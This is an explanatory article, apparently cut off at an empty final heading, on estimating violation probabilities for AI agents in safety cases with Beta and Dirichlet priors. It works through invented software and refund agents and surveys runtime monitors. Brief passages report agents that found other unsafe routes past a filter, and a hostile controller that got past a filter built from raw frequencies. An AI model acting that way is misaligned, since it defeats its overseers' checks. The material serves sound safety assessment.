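# Quantifying uncertainty in safety cases for AI agents with Bayesian priors

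## What a safety case claims and what a Bayesian estimate adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades, and since 2024 AI companies and government institutes have adopted them for the most capable AI models. Many of those models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can do a task well one time and badly the next, so a claim that it is safe is partly a claim about probabilities, which nobody knows exactly. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can state a belief about these probabilities before testing, update it with the test results and report how much uncertainty remains.

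### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant complying with design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about that approach, because a developer could follow every rule without assessing the whole system. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

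Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives that define "safe enough"; a scope that specifies the system, its users and the conditions under which the case holds; evidence; and arguments for why the evidence is sufficient. In their sketch for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. An objective of this kind is the top claim of the case, and the developer breaks it down into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to assess with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that links what we know or assume to the claim.

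In this invented example, a company wants an AI agent to maintain its software. In each run, the agent takes one ticket that describes a fault, edits the code, runs the tests and submits a change. The engineers have sorted everything the agent can do at a step into a short list of outputs, and they forbid two of them: writing to the live customer database, and sending a password or key outside the company. A run with at least one forbidden output is a violation. The safety case's top claim is that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 is a violation, given the usual kinds of ticket and the agent's present tools and permissions.

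The main claim depends on four sub-claims. The two forbidden outputs must cover the harms that matter, the logs must catch every instance of those outputs, the test tickets must resemble the tickets the agent will meet in use, and the probability of a violation must be below 1 in 1,000. Statistical inference addresses only the last sub-claim, and it relies on the other three.

A probability estimated from test runs still needs an argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for basing a claim of no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without that reasoning. An engineer would make the same mistake by citing 500 runs without a failure as support for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, without explaining how 500 runs could support that claim. Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers rely too heavily on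 tests before release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and testing is one step among many. On that view, a probability from test runs can support only one branch of the safety case.

The number also needs a unit, because a probability per run differs from a probability per deployment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes in its definition a requirement that the estimated chance of the AI systems causing a catastrophe be below a threshold, for example 0.1%. The paper also lets developers assign probabilities to individual claims and combine them, though safety engineers disagree about this practice. Its 0.1% covers a whole period of deployment, whereas the company's 1 in 1,000 covers a single run. An agent exactly at the company's limit will commit about ten violations in 10,000 runs.

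### Why a pass rate does not answer the question

The company tests its agent on 500 tickets and finds no violations. The observed pass rate is 100%, which is higher than the 99.9% in the claim.

But an agent whose true chance of a violation is 2 in 1,000 per run, twice the limit, still has about a 37% chance (0.998^500) of completing 500 independent runs without one. For an agent with a true chance of 1 in 10,000, the figure is about 95%. A clean record is therefore unsurprising from either agent, even though the first fails the claim. The pass rate covers only the 500 runs in the log, whereas the claim is about future runs.

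The usual error bar is misleading when every test passes. Its width depends on the standard error, √(r(1−r)/n) for a pass rate r over n tests, which is zero when r is 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows such intervals shrinking to zero width on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. An assessor who took that error bar at face value would report with certainty that the agent is perfectly safe, even after only three tests.

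A pass rate also doesn't show the mix of tasks behind it. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* that two systems with the same average score can behave very differently when the inputs in use differ from those in the test. They weight their results by the operational profile, the distribution of tasks and conditions that the system will encounter in use.

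### Chance and ignorance

An assessor faces two kinds of uncertainty about whether an agent's next run will be a violation. The first is chance in the agent's behaviour. Even an assessor who knew the exact probability p that a run is a violation could not say whether the next run would be clean. The second is the assessor's ignorance of p. More test runs reduce this ignorance, but only a change to the agent or its surroundings can lower the chance of a violation.

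*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between chance and ignorance when scoring language models on mathematics problems. It assumes that each problem has an underlying probability that the model's answer falls into a given category, which an evaluator could learn exactly only from an unlimited number of trials. With a limited number, the evaluator has only an estimate and should report its uncertainty. The company's top claim includes a limit on chance (1 in 1,000) but doesn't state how sure the company is that the limit holds. A fuller version would be "given the test results and our prior assumptions, we are 95% sure that p is below 1 in 1,000."

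### Prior, likelihood and posterior

To make a statement of that form, the assessor treats the unknown p as a quantity with a probability distribution of its own. The prior is that distribution before the test runs: it spreads a total probability of one over the possible values of p, with more on the values that the assessor finds more plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded results for each possible value of p. For 500 clean runs it is (1−p)^500. Bayes' rule combines the two:

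posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The assessor multiplies the two curves and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of p given the runs. This shifts probability toward values of p that make the record more likely.

For a single unknown probability, the convenient prior is a Beta distribution. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to

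p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

The mean of a Beta(a, b) prior is a/(a+b). With a = b = 1 the curve is flat, so every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. Suppose n runs contain v violations. The likelihood is proportional to p^v × (1−p)^(n−v), and multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters a + v and b + n − v. A prior is conjugate to the likelihood when the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here, and this lets the assessor update by counting the runs with and without violations.

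With the flat prior and 500 clean runs, the company's posterior is Beta(1, 501). Because the first parameter is 1, the posterior probability that p exceeds x is (1−x)^501. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives x ≈ 0.0060, the 95% credible bound. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that p lies below this bound, whereas a confidence interval does not assign a probability to p.

After 500 runs without a violation, the company can say with 95% probability that the violation rate is below 6 in 1,000, but it wanted to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. The posterior probability of that claim is 1 − 0.999^501, or about 39%. With the same prior, the 95% bound would reach 1 in 1,000 only after 2,994 clean runs.

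Reporting a bound instead of an average matters because an average doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(10, 990) both have a mean of 1%, but their 95% upper bounds are about 3.0% and 1.6%, because the second represents ten times as much information. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for agents that learn by trial and error and have to avoid unsafe states while learning. An agent that ranks actions by expected risk alone may choose one whose low estimate is based on very little data, so the paper's method tracks the variance of the risk along with its mean.

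All these figures depend on the prior, and they depend on it heavily when few or no violations have been recorded. Tunctürk and colleagues tested language models that extract hazard statements from a chemicals agency's web pages. On pages with two or more statements, one of the models, GPT-5-mini, made no errors in 70 runs. The researchers computed the posterior mean failure probability under 32 prior settings from a stated range and got values from 0.0003 to 0.026. The highest value is dozens of times the lowest, on identical data. The range covers only posterior means, so it leaves out the uncertainty around each one and is not a credible interval. The 70 runs were ten repetitions on each of seven substances, so they provide less information than 70 separate tasks would.

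### One row with several outputs

A Beta distribution handles a yes-or-no question such as whether a run is a violation. At each step, however, the company's agent produces one of several outputs, and the engineers want a probability for each. The list of those probabilities, which sum to one, is a row. Call them p₁ to pₖ. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to a whole row. It has one positive parameter for each output, a₁ to aₖ, and Lin (2016), in *On The Dirichlet Distribution*, gives its density as

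Γ(A) / (Γ(a₁) × … × Γ(aₖ)) × p₁^(a₁−1) × … × pₖ^(aₖ−1)

where A is the sum of the parameters. The fraction in front, in terms of the gamma function Γ, only makes the total probability equal one. With two outputs the formula reduces to the Beta density.

Each pᵢ has mean aᵢ/A and variance aᵢ(A − aᵢ)/(A²(A + 1)). Multiplying every parameter by ten leaves the means unchanged and shrinks the variances roughly tenfold. The sum A, called the prior weight, therefore measures how tightly the prior is concentrated around its means.

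The update works as it did for the Beta distribution. Suppose the log contains n₁ outputs of the first kind, n₂ of the second, and so on up to nₖ. If each output is an independent draw from the same row, the likelihood is proportional to p₁^n₁ × … × pₖ^nₖ. Multiplying by the prior makes the exponent of each pᵢ equal to aᵢ + nᵢ − 1. The result is another Dirichlet density, with parameters a₁ + n₁ to aₖ + nₖ. Hariri and colleagues derive the rule for graded answers, and Mitta and colleagues derive it for one observation at a time. Each observation adds 1 to a single parameter, so the order of the observations doesn't matter.

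The parameters of the prior thus behave like counts from earlier observations. After N observations, the posterior mean of pᵢ is (aᵢ + nᵢ)/(A + N), which is an average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, weighted in the ratio A to N. After 200 observations, a prior with A = 3 has little effect on the posterior mean for a common output. For an output that never occurred, nᵢ is zero, so the numerator is just the prior parameter aᵢ.

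A safety claim usually concerns several outputs rather than one. The company cares about the total probability of its two forbidden outputs, which has a Beta distribution. This follows from one way of building a Dirichlet distribution, which is to draw an independent gamma variable for each output, with shape aᵢ and a common scale, and divide each variable by the sum of them all. Independent gamma variables with a common scale add up to another gamma variable, whose shape is the sum of their shapes. The variables for the forbidden outputs therefore add up to one gamma variable, and those for the permitted outputs add up to another. The total forbidden probability is the first sum divided by the total of both, which is a Beta variable. Lin uses this step to find the distribution of a single output's probability, and it works equally well for a group. If the forbidden outputs' parameters add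 up to g and all the parameters add up to A, the total forbidden probability has a Beta(g, A − g) distribution.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses such a total to assess a classifier that can succeed, raise a false alarm or miss something. The unknown failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of the last two outcomes. Under a Dirichlet prior on the probabilities of all three, that sum would have a Beta distribution.

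Here is the company's row for steps of ordinary work, with a prior of weight 3 and a log of 200 steps.

| Output | Prior parameter | Count | Posterior parameter | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted edit or command | 1 | 180 | 181 | 0.892 |
| Request for human help | 1 | 20 | 21 | 0.103 |
| Write to the live database (forbidden) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Password or key sent outside (forbidden) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
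| Sum | 3 | 200 | 203 | 1 |

The forbidden parameters add up to 1 and the permitted ones to 202, so the total forbidden probability has a Beta(1, 202) distribution. Its mean is 1/203, or 0.49%. The 95% credible bound is the value of x at which (1−x)^202 = 0.05, or about 1.47%.

Bounding the two forbidden outputs separately and adding the results overstates the risk. Each has a 95% bound of about 0.95%, which gives a sum of 1.9%, but the two probabilities are unlikely to both be near their upper ends.

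If the agent then writes to the live database at step 201, the parameter for that output rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the total probability of a forbidden output now follows Beta(2, 202). The mean doubles to 0.98% and the bound rises to 2.3%. One event has this much effect because the forbidden outputs' parameters previously summed to only 1, all from the prior.

The arithmetic is exact, but it covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of observations. Hariri and colleagues warn that their method does not correct for a biased dataset, differences between test and use, or poorly defined categories. In the company's safety case, these problems fall under the other sub-claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

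The row also describes single steps, whereas the top claim is about runs. If the forbidden probability were at its first bound of 1.47% per step, a run with 40 steps of ordinary work would contain a forbidden output about 45% of the time. The agent may also behave quite differently after an error, so that condition needs its own row, and the estimate needs probabilities for moving from one condition to the other. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) likewise puts a Dirichlet prior on each row of transition probabilities and updates each row separately.

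## Describing the agent as a finite controller and stating the claim

A finite controller is a model with a small set of states, a probability for each move between them, and a probability for each output in each state. It extends the single row of probabilities above to whole runs.

The calculations from here on use a simpler invented agent, which handles refund requests for an online shop. At each step it produces one of four outputs: a message to the customer, a look-up in the shop's records, a refund the shop's rules allow, or a refund that breaks them. Only the rule-breaking refund is forbidden. The agent has two states, ordinary work (W) and recovery from a failed tool call (R).

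### From a transcript to a state

A language model agent chooses its next output from its transcript, which contains its instructions, the customer's messages, its own earlier outputs and the results of its tool calls. The transcript is the agent's real state, and it grows at every step. Even if an assessor ignores the wording and records only which of the four outputs occurred at each step, 20 steps allow 4²⁰ histories, about 1.1 trillion. A test of 1,000 runs almost never reaches the same transcript twice, so the assessor cannot estimate a separate probability for each transcript by counting.

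An abstraction is a rule that assigns every transcript to one of a few states. For the refund agent, a step belongs to R if the most recent tool call failed, and to W otherwise. A short program can apply this rule to the log, whereas the states in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* are hidden, so an assessor has to infer them.

The abstraction discards most of the transcript, so the model is accurate only under the Markov assumption that, given the present state, the earlier history doesn't change the probabilities of the next output or the next state. The full transcript satisfies this assumption trivially because it contains the history, but W and R may not. For example, an agent in W that has already recovered from three failed calls may treat a customer differently from an agent in W that has had no trouble.

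*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that predicts unsafe behaviour by agents, and it names the Markov assumption as a primary threat to its results. If the abstraction is too coarse, the estimated probabilities are biased. The paper's error guarantee doesn't cover that bias, and more runs won't remove it. The remedy is to change the states, for example by separating ordinary work after a failure from ordinary work before one.

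### The parts of a finite controller

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, formally define a stochastic Moore machine. It has sets of internal states, inputs and outputs. The current state and input determine the probability of each next state. In their version, a function assigns each state exactly one output.

*Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) uses a version in which the output is random as well, and that version suits the refund agent better. One step of it works like this:

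1. In state s, the agent produces output o with probability p(o | s).
2. The environment returns an input i, such as a customer's reply or an error from the payment service.
3. The controller moves to state s′ with probability μ(s′ | s, i).

Another distribution gives the state in which a run starts. The two versions can describe the same behaviour, because an assessor can turn each pair of state and output into a separate state. The refund agent would then have eight states with one output each. Two states with four outputs each are more convenient here, because each state then has one row of output probabilities, and each row can have its own Dirichlet prior.

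For the refund agent, step 3 is deterministic. A failed call puts the controller in R, a successful call puts it in W, and a customer's reply leaves its state unchanged. The randomness comes from the agent's choice of output and from the environment.

### The controller together with its environment

Let e stand for the condition of the environment, for instance whether the payment service is working. Let q(e′, i | e, o) be the probability that the environment responds to output o by moving to condition e′ and returning input i. The probability that the agent and its environment together move from (s, e) to (s′, e′) is then

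T(s′, e′ | s, e) = Σₒ Σᵢ p(o | s) × q(e′, i | e, o) × μ(s′ | s, i)

where the sums run over every possible output and input. The right-hand side depends only on the present pair, so the pairs form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state's probabilities depend on the current state alone.

Assessors rarely know q, but they can count how often the agent moves between its own states in realistic test runs. These counts average over the environment's behavior, so the resulting probabilities describe the agent and its environment jointly. For example, the refund agent moves from W to R when it calls a tool and the tool fails, so a less reliable payment service would raise that probability even if the agent did not change. The counts therefore apply only to the operational profile of the test. Leaving out e also makes the Markov assumption less plausible, because failures cluster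 during an outage.

A team that expects its environment to change can log the inputs and estimate the agent's part separately. It can then replace q and keep the agent's rows, provided the agent still responds to each input as before. This approach requires a model of the environment, which for a refund agent includes a model of its customers.

If the environment is known completely, exact calculation can take the place of estimation. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do this for small simulated tasks. In one of them the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, and each move goes in the intended direction only about a third of the time. Their tool requires five things:

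- a complete probabilistic model of the environment
- the language model that chooses the actions
- a function that turns each state into a prompt
- a function that reads an action from the model's reply
- a safety property in formal logic, such as a limit on the probability of running out of fuel

The tool prompts the language model in each state its choices can lead to, adds the states that may follow, and passes the finished Markov chain to a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of failure. This works because the prompt contains only the current state, so there are no more prompts than states. Gross and colleagues also fix the random seeds, so the same prompt always produces the same action. The refund agent meets neither condition, since its prompt is the whole transcript and its outputs vary from run to run.

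### Who chooses the states

In *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), the developers choose the states and actions by hand. They list them in a configuration file and add a logging call to the agent's code, and AgentGuard updates the transition probabilities as the agent works. The paper's example is an agent that repairs software. Its states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix, and its actions are its tools. A reviewer can understand such a list immediately, but the developers have to revise it whenever the agent changes.

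ProbGuard also relies on experts to write predicates, which are statements about the agent and its surroundings that are either true or false. For a household agent that must not leave a hot stove unattended, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. A state is one combination of true and false values for these predicates. Because the predicates come from the safety rule, the states track the conditions that make up the hazard. The experts also specify which moves between states are possible, so that a car that has crashed can't then reach its destination. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible move before computing its probability. The resulting estimates equal the posterior means under a Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to 1, so a possible move that has never occurred still has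 a positive probability.

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, replace the hand-written list with a decision tree learned from logs. At each tool call their software records selected variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. It then looks for the yes-or-no question about these variables that best separates the snapshots by the tool the agent used next. The measure is entropy,

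H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of snapshots followed by each tool. Entropy is zero if the same tool always follows and 1 if two tools follow equally often. The software picks the question that lowers the average entropy most, splits the snapshots, and repeats the search within each group until no question helps enough. The final groups are the states.

Koohestani and colleagues tried this on an agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary traces and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. The model detected traces of abnormal length and traces with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance. They suggest some states were too broad. TriCEGAR's design includes a step to split such states, but the prototype doesn't have it yet.

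AgentGuard and TriCEGAR both build a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probabilities of each action's results but not of the agent choosing that action. The model checker can report the highest and lowest probability of an outcome over every way of choosing tools. That range is a useful warning for a running agent, but it is poorly suited to the shop's claim. If the model includes the forbidden refund, the highest probability is 1, because the worst way of choosing tools always makes that refund. If the log contains no such refund, the probability is 0, because TriCEGAR treats unseen transitions as absent and leaves the refund out of the model. The shop needs to know how often this agent would make the refund, so its model must include the probability of each choice the agent makes.

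Two other methods learn states from the agent's behaviour. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes each step by features such as the tool type, an error code and whether the step is a retry, and groups similar steps into clusters. It chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares each step's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. The method recovered the timing of successes well on held-out traces, but those traces came from artificial Markov chains, so the result doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

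In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorts the agent's steps into categories. An algorithm then arranges the resulting sequences in a tree and merges branches that continue in statistically similar ways. Two steps in the same category can end up in different states if different behaviour tends to follow them, so the states can retain some of the relevant history.

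All three learned abstractions group steps by the agent's ordinary behaviour, which may not reveal the conditions that matter most for safety when violations are rare. If TriCEGAR's tree instead sorted snapshots by whether the run later broke a safety rule, it would never split on 1,000 clean runs, because every snapshot would have the same label and the entropy would be zero from the start. The shop's engineers therefore have to justify separating R from W by their own judgement that failed tool calls make improper refunds more likely. A learned abstraction can still help them find ordinary patterns they have overlooked.

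### How many states

Once the inputs are averaged out, a controller with K states and M outputs has K(K − 1) free transition probabilities and K(M − 1) free output probabilities. The refund agent has 2 + 6 = 8 in total. An abstraction with five predicates can have 32 states, and with four outputs it would have 1,088 free probabilities. A log of 20,000 steps would then average 625 steps per state, with far fewer for the rare states, which are often the dangerous ones.

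The Markov assumption is likely to fail if there are too few states, but if there are too many, some rows have almost no data and the prior determines their probabilities. Koohestani and colleagues propose limiting the size of their tree and checking it on traces not used to build it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends reporting the features and the number of states with every estimate, since there is no single correct way to map traces to states.

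An assessor can also treat the number of states as unknown and put a prior on it. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016), in *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, do this for an agent that must predict another agent's actions. The action probabilities in each state of the other agent's controller have a symmetric Dirichlet prior. The current state, action and observation determine the next state, but the predicting agent doesn't know which state that is.

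The paper uses a stick-breaking prior for these unknown destinations. It represents the total probability as a stick of length one. Breaking off a random fraction gives the first state's share, breaking off a random fraction of what remains gives the second state's share, and so on without end. A larger value of the parameter α tends to make the pieces smaller, which favours controllers with more states. The posterior covers controllers of different sizes, and complex behaviour shifts it toward larger ones. It has no simple formula, so Panella and Gmytrasiewicz approximate it by random sampling, using a program that changes one transition at a time and occasionally splits a state or merges two.

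*A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (2016) starts from a simpler model with a finite, known set of states and a symmetric Dirichlet prior on each state's action probabilities. The refund example also fixes its states in advance, so a reviewer can check the arithmetic by hand. A prior over the number of states would not solve the problem of clean logs, because the model would still learn its states from the logged behaviour.

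### Which outputs count as forbidden

A violation counts only if a program or a person can recognise it in the log, so someone has to turn the shop's refund policy into a precise test. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specifying and enforcing safe behaviour and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A shop that asks a language model to write its test should check the result by hand.

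Some harms are spread over several steps. Two refunds for the same order may each be within the limit but together exceed the price, so the test for the second refund must account for the first. Other harms come from inaction. Wang and colleagues give the example of a traffic rule requiring a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. To check it, they add a counter that runs down over 100 control cycles and enters a violation state if the car still hasn't moved. The counter has 103 possible values, but it follows a fixed rule, so it adds no unknown probabilities.

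A narrow definition can also miss other forms of harm. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of tool-using agents in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but the problem also applies to the shop. If the shop forbids only improper refunds, a run in which the agent gives the customer the same sum as store credit will count as clean. It is safer to define the forbidden output by its effect, as any transfer to a customer that the rules don't allow.

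### The refund agent's record and the claim

The shop tests its agent in 1,000 runs. To keep the arithmetic simple, every run has exactly 20 steps. Real runs vary in length, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* handles this by adding two end states, success and failure, which the chain never leaves. Here is the refund agent's record.

| State | Steps | Forbidden outputs | Next step in W | Next step in R | Run ended |
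|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 19,600 | 0 | 18,296 | 320 | 984 |
| R | 400 | 0 | 304 | 80 | 16 |

A run of 20 steps contains 19 moves, so the record has 19,000 moves. Every run started in W, before any tool call could fail. The agent went to R in 320 of the 18,616 moves that started in W (1.7%) and stayed in R in 80 of the 384 that started in R (21%). On average, a run spent 19.6 steps in W and 0.4 in R.

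The top claim is that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 is a violation. To express it in terms of the controller, let f_W and f_R be the probabilities of the forbidden output at a step in W and at a step in R. Let θ be the probability that a run of 20 steps, starting in W, contains at least one forbidden output. The claim is then

θ < 0.001

for requests like those in the test, with the agent's present tools and permissions. Under the model, four unknown numbers determine θ: f_W, f_R, the probability of moving from W to R, and the probability of staying in R. The three permitted outputs don't need separate probabilities, because the claim doesn't distinguish between them.

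The table counts moves and outputs separately, which treats the next state as independent of the output. This is a simplification, since only a tool call can fail. It is harmless here because the only move probabilities needed to calculate θ are those for moves that follow permitted outputs, and every move in this record follows one.

If f_W and f_R were equal, each would have to be below about 1 in 20,000 per step for θ to stay under the claimed limit, and the whole test contains only 20,000 steps.

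The model has two states because the two probabilities may be very different. If f_W is zero and f_R is 1 in 400, recovery steps alone bring θ to about 1 in 1,000, and the agent still has a 37% chance of completing 400 recovery steps without a forbidden output. If the payment service then deteriorates and the agent moves from W to R five times as often, with nothing else changed, the agent spends about 1.8 steps per run in recovery. θ rises to between 4 and 5 in 1,000, an increase that a single-state model would not predict.

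## Updating the priors from recorded runs

The refund agent has four unknown rows, one of output probabilities and one of transition probabilities for each of W and R. The assessor can update each row separately, by the same addition of counts that worked for a single row, because the log records the agent's state at every step and the rows are independent under the prior. One large distribution over all four rows is therefore unnecessary.

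### Why the rows separate

Take a run of only four steps. In W the agent looks up an order, then looks up a payment, and the second call fails. In R it repeats the look-up successfully. Back in W, it sends the customer a message. If t(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, the probability of this run is

p(look-up | W) × t(W | W) × p(look-up | W) × t(R | W) × p(look-up | R) × t(W | R) × p(message | W)

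The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the assessor can sort the factors by row. The output row for W supplies p(look-up | W)² × p(message | W), the output row for R supplies p(look-up | R), and the transition rows supply the rest. More runs only add factors of the same kinds. The likelihood of the whole log is therefore

Πₛ Πₒ p(o | s)^m(s, o) × Πₛ Πₛ′ t(s′ | s)^n(s, s′)

where m(s, o) is the number of times the agent produced output o in state s, and n(s, s′) is the number of moves from s to s′. If the prior is also a product, with one Dirichlet density for each row, the posterior is a product too. Koloydenko, Kuljus and Lember (2020), in *MAP segmentation in Bayesian hidden Markov models*, derive this result for proteins, where the states are types of folding and the outputs are amino acids. Every row keeps a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the prior parameters plus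 that row's counts. Lember, Gasbarra and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation of Viterbi path in Bayesian hidden Markov models*, point out that once the states are known, the outputs add no information about the transition probabilities.

When the states are hidden, the likelihood no longer factors into rows. A 20-step run that starts in W could have followed any of 2¹⁹ = 524,288 paths through the two states, and its likelihood is a sum over all of them. This problem doesn't arise for the refund agent because a short program can read the state from the log.

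Treating the rows as independent also has a drawback, because the 19,600 clean steps in W don't update the prior for R. A joint prior could express the belief that an agent careful in ordinary work is probably careful after an error as well. But the shop's engineers separated the two states because they suspect the opposite, so they shouldn't treat a good record in W as evidence that the agent is careful in R.

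The probabilities within a row depend on one another because they sum to one. Mitta and colleagues give the covariance of two entries as −aᵢaⱼ/(A²(A + 1)), where A is the sum of the row's parameters. The covariance is negative because a higher probability for one entry leaves less for the others.

### The four rows of the refund agent

If the assessor sets every prior parameter to 1, each output row has a prior weight of 4 and each transition row has a prior weight of 2. For each row, the table gives the posterior for the entry that matters to the claim.

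| Row | Entry | Count | Row total | Posterior | Mean | 95% bound or interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in W | Forbidden refund | 0 | 19,600 | Beta(1, 19603) | 0.0051% | below 0.0153% |
| Outputs in R | Forbidden refund | 0 | 400 | Beta(1, 403) | 0.25% | below 0.74% |
| Moves from W | To R | 320 | 18,616 | Beta(321, 18297) | 1.72% | 1.54% to 1.92% |
| Moves from R | Staying in R | 80 | 384 | Beta(81, 305) | 21.0% | 17% to 25% |

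In W, the forbidden refund has a prior parameter of 1 and a count of zero, so its parameter stays at 1. The three permitted outputs have prior parameters that sum to 3 and a combined count of 19,600, so their updated parameters sum to 19,603.

The bound for the forbidden refund is almost 50 times higher in R than in W. The agent behaved perfectly in both states, but it took 49 times as many steps in W.

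Koloydenko and colleagues illustrate the update with urns. The urn for outputs in R starts with four balls, one for each kind of output. At every step in R, someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. After 400 permitted outputs, the urn holds 404 balls, one of which still represents the forbidden refund.

A Markov chain with known probabilities omits the extra ball, which changes the predictions for whole runs. Before any data, the probability of staying in W at each move averages 1/2 under the uniform prior. If it were known to be exactly 1/2, an agent starting in W would stay there for all 19 moves of a run with probability 1 in 524,288. Under the uniform prior, the chance is 1 in 20, because the staying probability might be close to 1. An assessor who replaces each row with its mean will therefore predict the next step correctly but get the probability of a whole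 run wrong.

### Why adding one to every count is a Bayesian estimate

Adding one to every count, as ProbGuard does, is a common practice. For a row with k possible outcomes and N observations, the estimate for an outcome seen nᵢ times is

(nᵢ + 1) / (N + k)

*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) traces this rule to Laplace, who derived it for two outcomes by what we would now call a Bayesian argument. When every Dirichlet parameter is 1, every exponent in the density is zero, so the density is constant and all rows are equally plausible. The posterior parameters are then nᵢ + 1 and sum to N + k, so the posterior mean is (nᵢ + 1)/(N + k), the same ratio the rule gives.

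The same holds for each row of a Markov chain's transition matrix. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) adds another reason for using the estimate, which is that it minimises the cross-entropy loss averaged over the prior. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the estimate gave to what happened next, so it is infinite if something happens that was given a probability of zero.

Writers disagree about how much evidence the uniform prior represents. *Bayesian Detection of Changepoints in Finite-State Markov Chains for Multiple Sequences* (2015) treats it as equivalent to having seen one transition from every state to every state. Pasanisi, Fu and Bousquet (2010), in *Estimating Discrete Markov Models From Various Incomplete Data Schemes*, subtract one from each parameter to get the number of imaginary observations, so the uniform prior counts as none. Both are correct, the first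 for the posterior mean and the second for the most probable value. For the forbidden refund in R, the mean is 1/404, as if someone had seen it once, while the most probable value is zero, the observed frequency.

Neither summary is a bound. The 95% bound in R is three times the mean, so reporting only the smoothed estimate leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Baheri and Wei (2026) show the danger of unsmoothed estimates in an experiment in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They logged 4,000 episodes of a competent agent working in a simulated file system. The agent never took either of the routes that lead to harm. They used these logs to build several filters that block risky tool calls. One filter used the raw frequencies, so it gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, certified zero risk and blocked nothing. A hostile controller behind that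 filter did harm in all 200 repetitions of the experiment. A filter built from Dirichlet posteriors stopped it every time but forbade 8.3% of the combinations of state and action.

### Moves ruled out by design

Adding one to every entry also gives a positive probability to moves that can't happen. In the eight-state version of the refund agent, each state pairs an original state with an output. A message in W can't lead to R, because only a failed tool call does that, so four of the eight moves from that state are impossible. Koloydenko and colleagues fix the impossible entries at zero and put a Dirichlet prior only on the rest.

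If the prior gives a move zero probability, no amount of data can change that. If the log later contains the excluded move, its likelihood is zero for every value the prior allows, so the posterior is undefined. The assessor should treat this as a sign that the state-assigning program has a fault or that the engineers were mistaken about the design.

The system's design, not the log, must justify setting a probability to zero. Koloydenko and colleagues took their zeros from a large collection of proteins, which is reasonable when the aim is to label ordinary proteins. Doing the same here would set the probability of a forbidden refund to zero in both of the agent's output rows, because none has occurred, and the bound would be zero by assumption. A payment system that rejects every refund the rules don't allow would be a better justification, but the safety case would then need evidence that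 this check works.

Baheri and Wei also need a list of everything a tool call can lead to. In their method, adding an unnecessary entry is always safe, but leaving out a possible one breaks the guarantee. Under a uniform Dirichlet prior, however, each unnecessary entry adds 1 to the row's total, which lowers the bound on a forbidden output. If the shop split its three permitted outputs into 30 finer kinds, the forbidden refund in R would have a Beta(1, 430) posterior, and its bound would fall from 0.74% to 0.69% with no new evidence. In a state the agent never visited, the bound would fall from 63% to under 10%. The engineers should therefore settle the list of outputs before they look at the results.

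### Rows with few counts

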